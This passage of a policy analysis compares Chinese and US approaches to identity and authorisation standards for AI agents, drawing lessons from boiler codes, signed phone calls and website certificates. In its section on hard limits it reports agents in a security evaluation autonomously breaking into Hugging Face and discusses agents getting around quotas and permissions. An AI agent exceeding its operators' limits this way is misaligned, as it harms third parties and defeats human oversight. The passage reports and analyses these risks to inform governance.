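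Whether users really have the final say needs a separate test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start doesn't give people enough oversight, and that too many prompts lead them to approve mechanically. *R-BED* plants errors among real work at a realistic pace and counts how many the reviewer catches. A system gets no credit for human oversight if its reviewers can't block or reverse an action.

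Test results would apply only to the tasks tested. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents task by task, so that an agent allowed to compare products isn't automatically allowed to buy them. But testing agents one at a time could still miss problems that arise when they deal with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for tests of how agents interact and for standardised identities.

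### Are hard limits enough?

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts trust quotas, permissions and shutdown to restrain agents, and think fears of losing control assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". Many American experts worry that agents could get around such limits and acquire more resources, for example through online trading or grey markets.

The Chinese experts' view has considerable merit. A bank enforces a credit ceiling with its own software, so if the ceiling is ¥10,000, the agent can't spend ¥10,001 from that account, whatever it is trying to do and however badly it misreads its task. Nobody needs to understand how the model makes decisions to enforce that limit.

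But the ceiling protects only that account, and only while the bank's software works. It also doesn't limit how many agents can make the same mistake, so a thousand agents with ¥10,000 each could lose ¥10 million.

Capable agents may also find ways past the limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hadfield and colleagues say the agents carried out the attack autonomously.

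OpenAI's limits may have been badly built, and better ones might have held. But OpenAI has far more expertise than most companies that will use agents, and a pump maker in Ningbo is unlikely to build better limits. The dispute over hard limits is largely about whether operators can close the gaps before agents find them. Quotas and permissions are probably enough to keep losses tolerable for most agents doing routine work. For the most capable agents, the July attack is a good reason not to rely on limits alone. The Implementation Opinions list loss of operational control among the risks that need research, which suggests less confidence than the experts Geopolitechs describes have.

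An identity standard doesn't help much to control an agent that has escaped its limits. The agent may still need an identity code to open a bank account, but it doesn't need one to exploit a flaw in someone's software.

### Surveillance and the case for tracing

To make it harder for the state to track ordinary people through a registry, He and colleagues divide the information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's names, while the State Information Center, under the economic planning agency, records which agents belong to the same person. Neither has the other's information, but both hold a matching reference number. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority has to get the number from the State Information Center and then have the ministry match it to a name. Businesses that deal with the agent never learn who owns it.

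Splitting the records between two bodies protects people from companies, hackers and curious officials better than a single database would. But it doesn't protect them from a state that can order both bodies to cooperate, and He and colleagues say that China's authorities can. The safeguards against improper requests are legal and procedural, not technical. The system doesn't notify people when an authority identifies them, and no single body can combine the two sets of records to check for abuse. Authorities could also start using powers meant for serious crime to pursue minor offences. He and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call the result "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They think the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the authority that does the tracing, and they decline to judge whether China meets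 that condition.

The same infrastructure could help control what people read. In measure 28 of the Implementation Opinions, the three bodies encourage publishers and platforms to develop agents for moderation and "public opinion guidance". Authorities with the power to suspend fraudulent agents could use it just as well against an agent that collects news they dislike. In He and colleagues' system, government agencies can ask to have all of a person's agents cut off without learning the person's name. The rules on which agencies may ask and how the person can appeal are still unsettled.

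The main argument for accepting some of this risk is that holding someone accountable for an agent requires tracing the agent to them. People can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue, as He and colleagues point out. Safeguards will fail to prevent some harm, and a damaged reputation doesn't compensate the victim.

That argument supports being able to trace an agent after serious harm, but it doesn't require every agent to register or every service to keep a permanent record of its calls. Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier that works like a licence plate. It doesn't reveal the owner's name, businesses can ignore it for low-risk dealings, and a neutral third party could hold sensitive details until a legal process required their release. A cryptographic version could keep the name locked until, say, three of five independent key holders agreed to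 release it. This would resist abuse better than the design proposed by He and colleagues, as they concede, though they expect that the state would appoint the key holders in practice.

They also recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers, and public statistics on how often authorities use those powers. If officials allow it, they hope to publish such a figure for their own system, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. They warn that even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the system deters misuse or that few people have registered.

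## Have standards made earlier technologies safer?

China's registry of AI agents is too new to have a safety record, but three older systems have one. Americans have built boilers to a common code for more than a century, websites have used certificates to prove their identity since the 1990s, and US phone companies began digitally signing calls on a large scale in 2021. Boilers became far safer, but phone calls, the closest parallel to identity codes for agents, have improved much less.

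### Steam boilers

The water in a steam boiler is far hotter than 100°C, and only pressure keeps it liquid. If the shell tears, much of the water flashes into steam and the boiler can fly through a building. According to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Sawmills and woodworking shops had 47 of the explosions, more than any other kind of workplace.

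In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. JF Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) recounts that the factory had just put an old boiler back into temporary service, and that the boiler went up through three floors and the roof. Inspections were haphazard at the time, and owners regularly turned up the pressure. Massachusetts made boiler rules law in 1908, according to Design World, and other states wrote their own, so manufacturers had to meet differing requirements. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a man who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it to satisfy all the state laws.

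The engineers' society ASME dates the idea of its common code to 1911, and it published the first edition in 1914. For a new boiler's shell, the code set this limit:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × strength of the seam) ÷ (radius × 5)

The code divides the pressure at which a boiler should burst by a safety factor of 5. Suppose the steel can withstand 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the riveted seam is 80% as strong as solid plate, and the radius is 36 inches. The shell should burst at about 611 pounds per square inch, so the code allows 122. An inspector can then test the boiler by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure to 183 pounds, one and a half times the permitted level. Cold water stores little energy, so a weak shell leaks instead of exploding.

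The boiler code was binding only where states put it into law. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* printed the code in full and required yearly internal and external inspections of most boilers.

Insurers helped too. Hartford, the company behind the 1880 figures, inspected the boilers it insured, and many states later accepted insurers' inspectors in place of their own. If a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a given year, and an explosion would cost the insurer $50,000, the expected cost is $100 a year. A $10 inspection that halves the risk cuts that cost by $50, so the insurer has a good reason to inspect properly.

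By the end of the twentieth century, boiler deaths were rare. The inspectors' national board counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years from 1992 to 2001. That is about 13 deaths a year in a country of some 270 million people, compared with 259 in a country of 50 million in 1880. The death rate per person fell by about 99%.

It is harder to say how much of that fall the code caused, because engineers were making better boilers anyway. Steel replaced iron, welding replaced rivets, and designs that kept the water in many small tubes left less of it to explode at once. Electric motors also replaced steam engines, so fewer people worked near a boiler. Similarly, the federal government regulated steamboat boilers from 1838, but it also paid for and published research on boiler technology, and the research may have saved more lives than the rules did.

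Better designs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Brockton boiler was old, and improving new boilers doesn't make an old one safer, but an inspector can condemn it. The code also forced changes on manufacturers who didn't want them. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes boiler makers who opposed limits on steam pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer, John C. Parker, who accused the society of underhand dealing. They would have had little reason to object if the code had only recorded what they already did.

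The code and the inspections probably improved safety a good deal, but national totals can't show by how much. Measuring their effect would require comparing states that adopted the code early with similar states that adopted it late.

### Signed phone calls

Callers can use software to display a false number on the recipient's phone. Some have good reasons, such as a doctor who calls from home and shows the surgery's number. Scammers do it to pose as a neighbour, a bank or the tax office. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, though the first contact was most often a text message, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

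The industry's answer was STIR/SHAKEN, a standard for signing the caller's number. An IETF working group designed the signatures (STIR), and American telecom bodies wrote the rules for using them (SHAKEN). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US Federal Communications Commission, explains how it works. A phone company gets a token from an administrator and exchanges it for a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. When a customer makes a call, the company signs the number and adds a grade, called an attestation:

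- *A*: the company knows the customer, and knows that the customer may use this number.
- *B*: the company knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
- *C*: the company can vouch for neither, often because the call came from another network.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the grade to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as spam or block it.

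STIR/SHAKEN works much like an agent's identity code and credential, and it has the same limit. It can confirm that a call comes from a certain number, but the caller may still be a fraudster.

STIR/SHAKEN also had the force of law almost from the start. The TRACED Act of December 2019 required the FCC to mandate it. Large phone companies had to comply by the end of June 2021, and nearly all the others by the end of 2023. The FCC keeps a database in which phone companies certify what they do about robocalls (calls that play a recorded or artificial voice). Other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there.

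Five years after the first deadline, only 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, and only 33.8% arrive with an A grade, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the share with an A grade at about 45%, but the two figures probably cover different traffic. TNS (2025) found that the largest companies signed 84% of the calls passing between them in the first half of 2025, while smaller companies signed only 21%. Many smaller companies still use older equipment that can't carry the signatures.

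Robocalls have not gone away, and the change in their number since either 2019 or 2020 does not look much like the record for boilers. YouMail, a call-blocking company and the source of all the totals here, counted 45.9 billion in 2020 (Fortune, 2021) and 52.5 billion in 2025 (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). That is a rise of 14%, but the 2020 total was low because call centres shut down early in the pandemic. The 2025 total is 10% below the 58.5 billion counted in 2019.

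Many robocalls, such as pharmacy reminders, are legal, so the total could hide a fall in the harmful ones, and for a while it seems to have done so. The Congressional Research Service reports that people credit the standard with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. But *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) found that spam robocalls had since reached a six-year high. The Independent reported that they averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024. In July 2026, telemarketing and suspected scam calls came to 2.13 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If the two counts cover the same kinds of call, that is 17% below the 2025 average, which may be an early sign of progress or only a one-month dip.

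The grades do help somewhat in identifying robocalls. TransNexus identified 1.6% of A calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B calls and 7.8% of C calls. But A calls are much more common, so about two in five signed robocalls have the top grade. Of every 10,000 calls that arrive, about 3,380 have an A, 570 a B and 800 a C, which gives roughly 54, 22 and 62 robocalls.

### Why signing did so little

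The company that grades a call is usually the company that earns money from it. A small phone company that carried ten million scam calls at a tenth of a cent each would earn $10,000, while the victims would bear the losses. A phone company that gives a scammer an A usually pays nothing, unlike a boiler insurer, which pays for the next explosion if it skimps on inspections. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed had given an A to 71% of their calls.

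Phone companies do sometimes pay penalties. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Lingo Telecom, which had given the calls an A rating, later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. But the FCC can't collect unpaid fines and has to refer them to the Department of Justice. The Congressional Research Service found that the department pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

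The worst offenders aren't hard to find. The FCC cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conferencing company, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined. The signature names the company that signed the call, so investigators can trace a scam faster. But other companies often keep accepting calls from a carrier after investigators have repeatedly traced scams to it, and they also earn money from those calls.

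The FCC was slow to exclude companies. It removed more than 1,300 from its database in August 2025, four years after the first signing deadline. Some soon refiled with corrected paperwork, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the certificates. In 2025, only seven companies lost their signing tokens because the FCC had removed them from the database, while 99 lost them for not paying their fees.

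Scammers also moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Unwanted automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Signing calls may not have caused much of that increase, since texts are cheap anyway, but a registry for one channel gives criminals a reason to use another. Many illegal calls also start abroad, out of reach of American courts.

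The official measure of success makes all this easier to overlook. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two telecom trade groups, point out that the FCC judges the technology by whether it authenticates caller ID, not by whether illegal calls fall. The technology works by that measure, and a regulator of AI agents could likewise report that every registered agent has a valid code while fraud by agents doubles.

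The FCC is now trying to fix several of these faults. In May 2026 it proposed requiring phone companies to make detailed checks on the companies that send them calls, tightening the rules for giving an A, and ending most exemptions. In the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), one of the three commissioners blamed "uneven results" on inconsistent compliance. On 19 November the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, citing scam calls and espionage, as Phillips reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026).

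### Website certificates

When someone visits their bank's website, an attacker on the same network could try to pose as the bank. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's name, then signs a certificate for the site. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and it shows a full-page warning if a certificate is out of date, has the wrong name or comes from an authority that isn't on the list. A credential service can likewise sign a certificate for an agent.

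This gives a few browser makers a power that the FCC has in law but not in practice. If Chrome, Safari and Firefox stop trusting a certificate authority, which they can do without any law, its certificates stop working for most people and it has nothing left to sell.

The weakness in 2011 was that any certificate authority could issue a certificate for any website, so every site depended on the least secure authority. If browsers trust 150 authorities and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in in a year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 78% (1 − 0.99^150).

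That summer a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One covered all of Google's main web addresses. Someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran, and could have read people's email. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. An Iranian Gmail user found that certificate in late August, seven weeks after the hacker issued it, only because Chrome had a built-in check for Google's own sites.

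DigiNotar had passed its audits, but investigators then found out-of-date software, a weak password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government also used these certificates, so Microsoft briefly delayed the change in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace them.

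Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can read a log, and its operator can add certificates but can't quietly remove or change one. The log combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs, then pairs the results, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any certificate would change that final fingerprint. Proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 fingerprints, since 2^30 is just over a billion.

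Since April 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't come with proof that they were publicly logged. A hacker who repeated the DigiNotar attack would have to either enter the false certificate in a public log, where Google would probably see it within a day or so, or leave it out and have Chrome reject it.

In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. More problems came to light, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018. But logs only help if someone reads them. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare discovered that a Croatian authority had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare's own monitoring had missed them.

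There is no good count of intercepted connections before and after the logs were introduced, because successful interceptions usually go unnoticed. Google's data show that certificates protected between 30% and 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015, and between 95% and 99% by about 2020. Free certificates and browser warnings about unprotected sites both contributed to the increase. The evidence that certificates made the web safer is therefore good but indirect. Certificates also don't protect users from a fraudulent site that has a valid certificate, as most phishing sites did by 2020.

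### What made the difference

| | Boilers | Phone calls | Website certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people count the failure? | Yes, explosions and deaths | Roughly | False certificates, once logs existed |
| Does the test track it? | Yes, the shell holds or it leaks | Only false numbers, not scams | Yes for false certificates, no for dishonest sites |
| Who can exclude offenders? | State inspectors and insurers | The FCC, slowly | Browser makers, within days |
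| Do failures lead to changes? | Yes, through regular new editions | Yes, over several years | Yes, including public logs after DigiNotar |

Phone calls do worst on the second and third rows of the table. The signature verifies the number, but the harm comes from the caller, and for years almost nobody lost access for abusing the system. The checker's interests also seem to matter a great deal. Insurers lose money when a boiler they cover explodes, and browser makers lose users if the web seems unsafe, but phone companies profit from the calls they grade.

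Boilers were also easier to make safe because their failures were accidental, whereas scammers deliberately look for ways around inspections, and no standard can stop them from looking. AI agents pose both problems, since an honest company's agent can malfunction as a boiler does, while a criminal will use whichever agent gets past the checks.

### Do agent standards meet these conditions?

China's identity codes could meet most of these conditions when used against impostors. A bank can count the payments that thieves make with stolen credentials, and a credential check tests for that kind of theft. Exclusion is weaker while the code is voluntary, because a suspended agent can still deal with anyone who doesn't check. Payment companies are the best candidates for the role that browsers play on the web, because there are few of them, most commercial agents will need one, and they often bear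 part of the loss from fraud. The log of registrations that Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center introduced in October 2026 resembles the public certificate logs that the web adopted after the DigiNotar breach, and it would help in the same way if agents' owners can search it for false entries.

For mistakes by genuine agents, such as the order for 400 pallets instead of 40, the standard meets almost none of the conditions. An identity check doesn't test for these mistakes. They are also hard to count, because a company may never learn that its agent paid too much for castings, whereas everyone in Brockton knew that the boiler had exploded. The mandatory safety requirements for agents that China's standards administration is planning could do more about such mistakes if they include tests of behaviour and not just paperwork, since DigiNotar was hacked despite having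 its paperwork in order.

A guiding document is easy to change, so it could be revised after accidents, but nobody has organised this yet. The companies that signed the Wuzhen convention promised to share information about risks with one another. Browser makers go further and expect certificate authorities to publish a report on each serious mistake, so that outsiders can learn from it and judge whether the fix is good enough.

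China could also collect better evidence than exists for boilers. Suppose registered agents make ten million payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and unregistered agents make one million, of which 100 are. The fraud rates are 20 and 100 per million, but the difference proves little, because honest companies are likely to register first. A fairer test would use the campaign to promote the standard in a hundred cities and districts. If half of them required identity codes for payments six months before the rest, officials could compare fraud in the two groups during those six months. They would need to count fraud by people as well as by agents, because criminals might go back to using the phone.

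## How does the United States pursue agent standards through industry?

American officials couldn't run that experiment because the United States has no national identity code for agents. Even government agencies lack a unified system for establishing an agent's identity, as federal official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The federal government leaves most of the work on agent standards to companies and tries to help them through NIST.

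On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small NIST unit that also tests advanced AI models, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its reasons resemble those of China's industry ministry. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, "innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if people can't rely on agents and agents can't work with each other. But the Chinese ministry had one of its institutes lead the drafting of a national protocol, while NIST wants industry to write the standards.

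### Three pillars

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three "pillars":

1. *Industry-led standards*: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for the companies that draft new ones. It also tries to keep the United States in a leading position on agents in international standards bodies.
2. *Community-led protocols*: NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, pays to develop and secure open-source software, including agent protocols.
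3. *Research*: NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. It also develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products.

The NSF's money could matter more than its short description suggests. Anyone can use an open protocol for free, so each company has a reason to let others pay for the protocol's upkeep. OpenSSL, the free encryption software behind a large share of secure websites, had one full-time employee when researchers found a serious flaw in it, known as Heartbleed, in 2014. Agent protocols have richer sponsors, but those sponsors will probably pay more readily for new features than for checking old code for flaws.

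### Is this industrial policy?

US government statements about AI set out the aims of an industrial policy. NIST's announcement lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one aim of the initiative. NSF's *Super Intelligence* likewise describes the agency's AI spending as a way to drive American global leadership and economic competitiveness. An executive order of June 2026 makes it US policy to protect the country's technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

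The United States uses much milder methods than China. NIST hasn't chosen a protocol or told anyone to buy one, whereas Washington once required its agencies to use the OSI networking standards, which it later abandoned. NIST can hold back because American companies started both MCP and A2A. If "industry-led" protocols become the standard, American firms keep their head start without any official having to pick them. A government whose companies are behind can't get that result by holding back.

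The initiative would make some sense even without rivalry with China, because companies can get stuck on incompatible designs and a common standard helps foreign companies too. A Chinese protocol that was clearly better at, say, helping agents find each other would be a harder case. NIST's technical staff would probably consider it seriously, since they have asked the public to suggest any standard that might help, but it would be more awkward for the officials responsible for "U.S. leadership."

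The budget is also small for an industrial policy. The centre gets $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Optics Valley district in Wuhan alone plans to spend about $48 million a year on becoming a "city of agents". The comparison is a little unfair, since the district is trying to attract companies and the centre isn't, and the NSF's grants are separate. Even so, the American programme looks like industrial policy in its aims, but its tools are modest.

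### What NIST has produced

| Date in 2026 | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Request for information on securing agents | Comments closed on 9 March |
| 5 February | Concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation | Comments closed on 2 April |
| From April | Listening sessions on what stops particular sectors from adopting AI | Meant to lead to projects in those sectors |
| August | Article on five weak identity practices | Advice |
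| October | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing | Voluntary |
| 27 October | Article on design tenets for agent identity systems | Advice |

None of these is a standard that a laboratory could check an agent against. The first two came out before the initiative launched, so it partly gave a name to work NIST had already begun.

Industry had started earlier still. The OpenID Foundation's working group on AI published a paper on agents' identity in October 2025, three months before NIST's request for information. The foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, replied to the request in March and described a gap between the detailed answers that people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The people who answered the request know these systems well, but many work for technology companies, banks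 and security vendors that have products to sell.

In the listening sessions, CAISI instead wanted to hear what discourages companies in particular sectors from using AI, especially agents, and then set up projects to "spur confident adoption". This could help a hospital that doesn't know how to give an agent access to its records, but it is less likely to involve people who worry about what other companies' agents might do to them.

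### Agents inside a company

Suppose a bank employee has an agent that reads her email, arranges meetings and looks up customers' accounts. The bank's software needs to distinguish the agent from the employee, decide which accounts the agent may open, and record what the agent does on her behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could do this with existing standards. NIST's cybersecurity centre would build working examples from commercial products in its laboratories, then publish a guide for others to copy.

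Most of the standards on their list are older than today's agents. OAuth lets users authorize software to act on their behalf, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who is logging in. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM creates and cancels accounts across many systems at once. The list omits A2A and includes only one protocol designed for AI, MCP, which already uses OAuth to control access.

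Its absence may reflect the project's narrow scope. Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside organisations, where companies can control and observe them more closely. They left out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages could cover agents that deal with the public. The first stage therefore covers the bank's employee, but not the pump maker in Ningbo and a haulier it has never dealt with. China's standard, by contrast, starts with strangers' agents that need to identify each other.

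There is a stronger case for public help with dealings between strangers than with companies' tracking of their own agents, because companies already have good reasons to solve the tracking problem themselves. It is still reasonable to start with tracking, since it is the easier problem and a bank that can't keep track of its own agents can't vouch for them to anyone else.

Booth and colleagues also asked readers questions that public accounts of China's standard leave open, such as whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk for a November conference. Nine months after the concept paper, the outline still described the demonstration project as "planned".

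### Five bad habits

NIST used the responses in an August article, *Back to the Future*, which warns that companies are repeating old security mistakes in their hurry to use agents.

| Practice | What can go wrong | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The employee gives the agent her password | The records can't show which of them made a payment | Credentials of the agent's own, linked to her |
| The agent carries a key that works for months | Anyone who copies the key can use it | Short-lived credentials for a narrow purpose |
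| The agent can reach whole systems | It deletes data that it never needed | Permissions limited to the task |
| The agent runs on her laptop under her account | It can do nearly everything she can | A sandbox, which closes it off from the rest of the laptop |
| The agent keeps asking for approval | She clicks "allow" without reading | Fewer requests, for example by approving a plan in advance |

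As the second row shows, simply shortening a key's lifetime can greatly reduce how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A thief who copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a key that lasts 90 days, but only five minutes for one that lasts ten minutes. NIST also recommends tying a credential to a private key, so that a copied credential is useless without that private key.

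Permissions can be narrow as well as short-lived. An older system might give the agent a general permission to "make payments". With Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension to OAuth, the bank could let the agent pay only one supplier, up to €400. This would not stop the agent from making an unwise payment of €390 to that supplier.

One reader of the article raised this problem in a comment. Another worried that after an agent gets permission, it may change tools or hand work to another agent until nobody can tell whether it is still doing what the user authorised. A commenter from Atsign, an identity company, argued that guidance won't cure bad habits that exist because they are the quickest way to get an agent working, so the safe way has to be made the easy one. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, and it seems right. The advice in the table is sound, but most of it already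 applied before agents existed, and companies ignored it then too.

Booth and three colleagues (2026) published the second article in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on 27 October. NIST had said in August that it would set out the principles of identity and authorisation that a durable agent system needs. Both articles are blog posts, which NIST can publish and revise faster than a formal guideline, but a buyer would have trouble writing them into a contract.

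Engineers elsewhere are turning similar ideas into specifications. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting. The OAuth group and a group that works on identities for running programs both discussed it, and a session called AUDIT looked at how to trace what agents do when they delegate work. Flanagan notes that little of this was new, since internet engineers have argued about delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and agents raise questions that were never properly settled.

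### The renamed centre and its incident practices

The October guidance on incidents comes from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the new name for CAISI. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This is the centre's third name; it began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute.

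The change is mostly in vocabulary. The centre's "SI agents" are what others call AI agents, and "super intelligence" in federal documents doesn't mean a system cleverer than people. Anyone searching for American policy on agents now has to try both terms.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It is meant to help them prevent, prepare for and respond to cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. It came out three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

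All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government, but they deal with a danger that identity standards barely cover. They are probably the most useful thing the centre has published for helping operators control the most capable agents.

### Who runs MCP and A2A?

Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. NIST doesn't control either of them. The foundation's members pay annual dues, and the eight in the highest-paying tier at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American.

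In Linux Foundation projects of this kind, each top-tier member usually appoints someone to the governing board, while the lower tiers together elect a few representatives. On a board with eight appointed seats and three elected ones, the top tier could win every majority vote on its own. But the board mainly handles the budget and the admission of new projects, and the people who run each protocol make the technical decisions.

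MCP kept its existing rules when it joined. Anyone can propose a change, but a proposal needs a sponsor among the maintainers, the engineers who look after the specification. Under those rules, the two engineers who created MCP at Anthropic could veto the other maintainers' decisions. A2A was run differently before it moved to the foundation. In 2025 its technical committee had one representative each from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. SAP, which is German, was the only company from outside the United States.

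Huawei and Lenovo joined the foundation after its launch. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so American companies need a licence to send it many kinds of technology. Published open-source code is generally exempt, so Huawei's engineers can read the specifications, submit code and argue publicly for changes. They could also become maintainers if the existing maintainers accepted them. Private exchanges of unpublished technology are legally riskier, although the US Commerce Department relaxed its rules in 2020 to let American companies work with Huawei on standards.

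An organization can exclude people out of caution even when the law doesn't require it. In May 2019 the engineering society IEEE, which also publishes standards, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A Chinese company that builds its products on MCP has to consider that something similar could happen to it.

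Membership gives Huawei a way to influence the protocols but little power to block anything. At ISO, each country has one vote, so China can look for allies. In this forum, a Chinese proposal succeeds if the maintainers like it, and most of the people who have shaped the two protocols work for American companies. That gives Beijing a fair reason to want its own forum, but also to send more engineers to this one.

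### Fast where companies want to move

Industry's main advantage is speed. Anthropic released MCP eight months before Chinese institutions launched their joint work on a protocol, and developers had found many of MCP's faults by the time China approved its own series of standards. When sessions turned out to be a poor design, MCP's maintainers removed them. A committee that needed votes from dozens of governments would have taken far longer.

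The US government has moved more slowly than American companies on agent standards. China went from a joint initiative to an approved seven-part series in ten months, while NIST had only a planned project nine months after its concept paper. NIST may be right to take its time, because a poor standard written quickly is worse than none. But its pace shows that the speed of the American effort comes from companies, which move fastest on problems that cost them money.

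Capture of the standards process by large firms is a serious worry, though no one has shown that it has happened. Companies that sell agents and their customers both want agents that connect easily and stay secure. They have less reason to want common records that would help a third party sue them. A large company can also keep ten engineers on a protocol full-time, while a small haulier or a consumer group can't spare one. The resulting standards can therefore neglect third parties and smaller organizations even if everyone acts in good faith. NIST could correct some of this by choosing different problems to work on, but its first identity project covers only the use of agents within a company, and the April sessions were about getting more sectors to adopt agents.

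### Voluntary guidance

NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the June 2026 order strengthened the government's cyber defences but didn't compel AI companies to share information about their latest models. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reported that his administration hadn't explained how it would check whether they comply.

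Voluntary NIST guidance can later become mandatory, however. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. The same could happen to a guide on agents' identity once NIST has written one. Until then, American buyers have less guidance to cite in contracts than Chinese buyers do, even though the Chinese series is also officially optional.

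### A centre close to the White House

The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent.

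Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The centre could use the money, but its test results would be much less useful if companies could get the bad ones softened.

The centre has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a new draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but advice on how to test AI systems doesn't replace the test results. The initiative's third pillar promised security evaluations that would help consumers compare products, and a hospital choosing between two agents can't use unpublished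 reports to compare them.

Political trouble in the federal government does little harm to MCP or A2A, which companies would keep funding even without NIST. It does more harm to independent testing, because companies have little reason to publish tests that their own agents failed.

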